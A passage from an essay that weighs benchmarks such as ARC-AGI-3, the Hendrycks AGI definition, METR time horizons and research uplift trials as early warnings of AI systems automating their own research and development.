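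An earlier model shows how misleading a low score can be. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the failure to the official software, so the result is weaker evidence of Moravec's paradox than it first appeared. With settings that retained its reasoning and compressed long histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a bad score, but the later results for other models point the same way.

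Researchers have also made great progress with little hardware. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, the best entry scored 91.25% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top systems, which ran an open model without internet access. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and recorded confirmed rules, rejected rules, and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Frieder attributes its performance to many separate design and training choices rather than any single one.

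That is a small version of the scientific method, which is the best reason to think ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to research. Faisal reports that the competition's organisers think the same abilities (setting goals, planning, memory and exploration) are behind this year's AI proofs in mathematics.

However, ARC-AGI has a mixed record as a warning of self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem while its official score was still low, so the warning would have come late. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in September, but in October OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. An AI finds out quickly in the games whether a guess was right, while in research this can take weeks and may never become clear. The scores also have little room left to rise. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas instead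 of new uses for known ones, which would bring it closer to research.

A perfect score also doesn't satisfy Chollet's definition, because his formula counts training data as well as moves. Astra used few moves, but it trained on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime.

### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues try to measure breadth directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at mental tasks. Their measure draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on how human test scores correlate.

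Hendrycks and his colleagues test ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored just under 60%. Both models are now old, and their totals are less interesting than their scores for storing long-term memories. Each got zero because it could not keep learning from experience after training.

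The definition leaves out physical skill, so an AI could score 100% and still fail Wozniak's coffee test. This definition is therefore closer to Good's than the coffee test is, although it only requires an AI to match an educated adult, while Good's requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest people.

A single total score is a bad guide to self-improvement because some abilities matter much more to research than others. An AI that is perfect except that it can't hear would score 90%, and so would one that is perfect except that it can't form new memories. Deafness would hardly slow down an AI researcher that works with code and text, but an AI that forgot every experiment would struggle to run a project that lasts for months, unless engineers gave it some substitute such as a very large set of notes. Hendrycks and his colleagues make a similar point about amnesia. They also use a separate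 term, "Recursive AI", for an AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, so they don't treat a high AGI score as a measure of that ability.

The separate scores would be more useful as a warning. If the score for long-term memory rose from near zero to human level, one common reason to expect research agents to need supervision would no longer apply.

### How long a task can it finish?

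METR's time horizon is closer to AI research, because most of its tasks involve software. METR times skilled people on each task and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. From the results it estimates the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

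Here *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 96% of one-hour tasks, 80% of tasks that take just under seven hours, and 50% of 27-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest figures on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers are easy to check, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, it would grow about tenfold, to roughly seven working weeks.

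Unlike a coffee test, this trend could show a self-improvement loop. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the doubling time should start to shrink, though a surge in spending on chips could have the same effect.

The doubling time is also the most reliable part of the estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong writer, repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

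### Tidy tasks and real work

The tasks themselves are a bigger problem. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour tidy problems and leave out the mess of real work. He used the scores of OpenAI's and Google's models on Epoch's index to estimate their METR time horizons, then compared the estimates with the companies' data on real tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

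Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because staff sometimes give an AI a task that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect AI could never reach an 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's October figures suggest a horizon of a few hours, which is still only perhaps a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

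METR has started to add tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Failing to design a useful evaluation is much more directly relevant to self-improvement than failing to make coffee, because designing good evaluations is part of AI research.

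### An infinite horizon

Ord has a more basic objection. A time horizon could become infinite while the AI still lacked important abilities.

If an AI has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task, its time horizon is about 34 hours. If the chance falls to 1%, the horizon doubles to about 69 hours, and if it falls to zero, the horizon is infinite. But over that whole range, the success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 98% to 100%.

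Ord says an AI with an infinite horizon might still lack continual learning, creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Another AI might also solve much harder problems, or solve the same ones with far less computing power. He doubts that an infinite horizon would shorten the generation time much, because the horizon measures duration, not speed.

The objection is strongest against people who extend the curve upwards and treat an infinite horizon as the arrival of superintelligence. It is weaker against modest uses of the horizon, because systems that complete longer tasks with fewer mistakes do let people delegate more research, and today's horizons are far from infinite.

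### Testing research directly

The most direct way to test whether AI can automate AI research is to give it AI research tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

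Only the AI model differed, so this comes close to the swap test that would show whether an "improver" has got better. METR could repeat it with each new generation. Successive speed-ups of 1.8, 2 and 2.3 would be worrying evidence that the gains were growing, while 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2 would suggest that they were fading. The weakness is that the task has a clear score and doesn't include choosing what to study. The pilot also measured how much AI helps people, and an AI could be an excellent assistant without being able to work alone.

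METR tries to judge that last ability in new models before their release. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It based this view partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and Anthropic could edit the text. The evaluation is therefore less independent than a coffee test in a stranger's kitchen, but it is far more relevant to an intelligence explosion.

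### Which test for which question

| Question | Most useful test | Result to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do physical work in places that nobody has prepared? | Many chores in many unfamiliar homes, with coffee as one of them | High success rates without human help, including on chores the robot has barely practised |
| Can AI learn and think about as broadly as people? | New ARC-AGI puzzles, together with the ten separate scores in *A Definition of AGI* | Quick learning from little experience, with no ability near zero |
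| Can AI automate AI research? | Repeated research trials, some with a clear score and some with an open question | Speed-ups that grow with each model, and good choices about what to study |

Time horizons help most with the last question, as long as some of the tasks need judgement. A government that wants early warning of a software intelligence explosion should therefore ask AI companies for research trials and doubling times. If it wants to know when AI could build and maintain its own chip factories without people, it should test robots in unfamiliar kitchens, and then on building sites.
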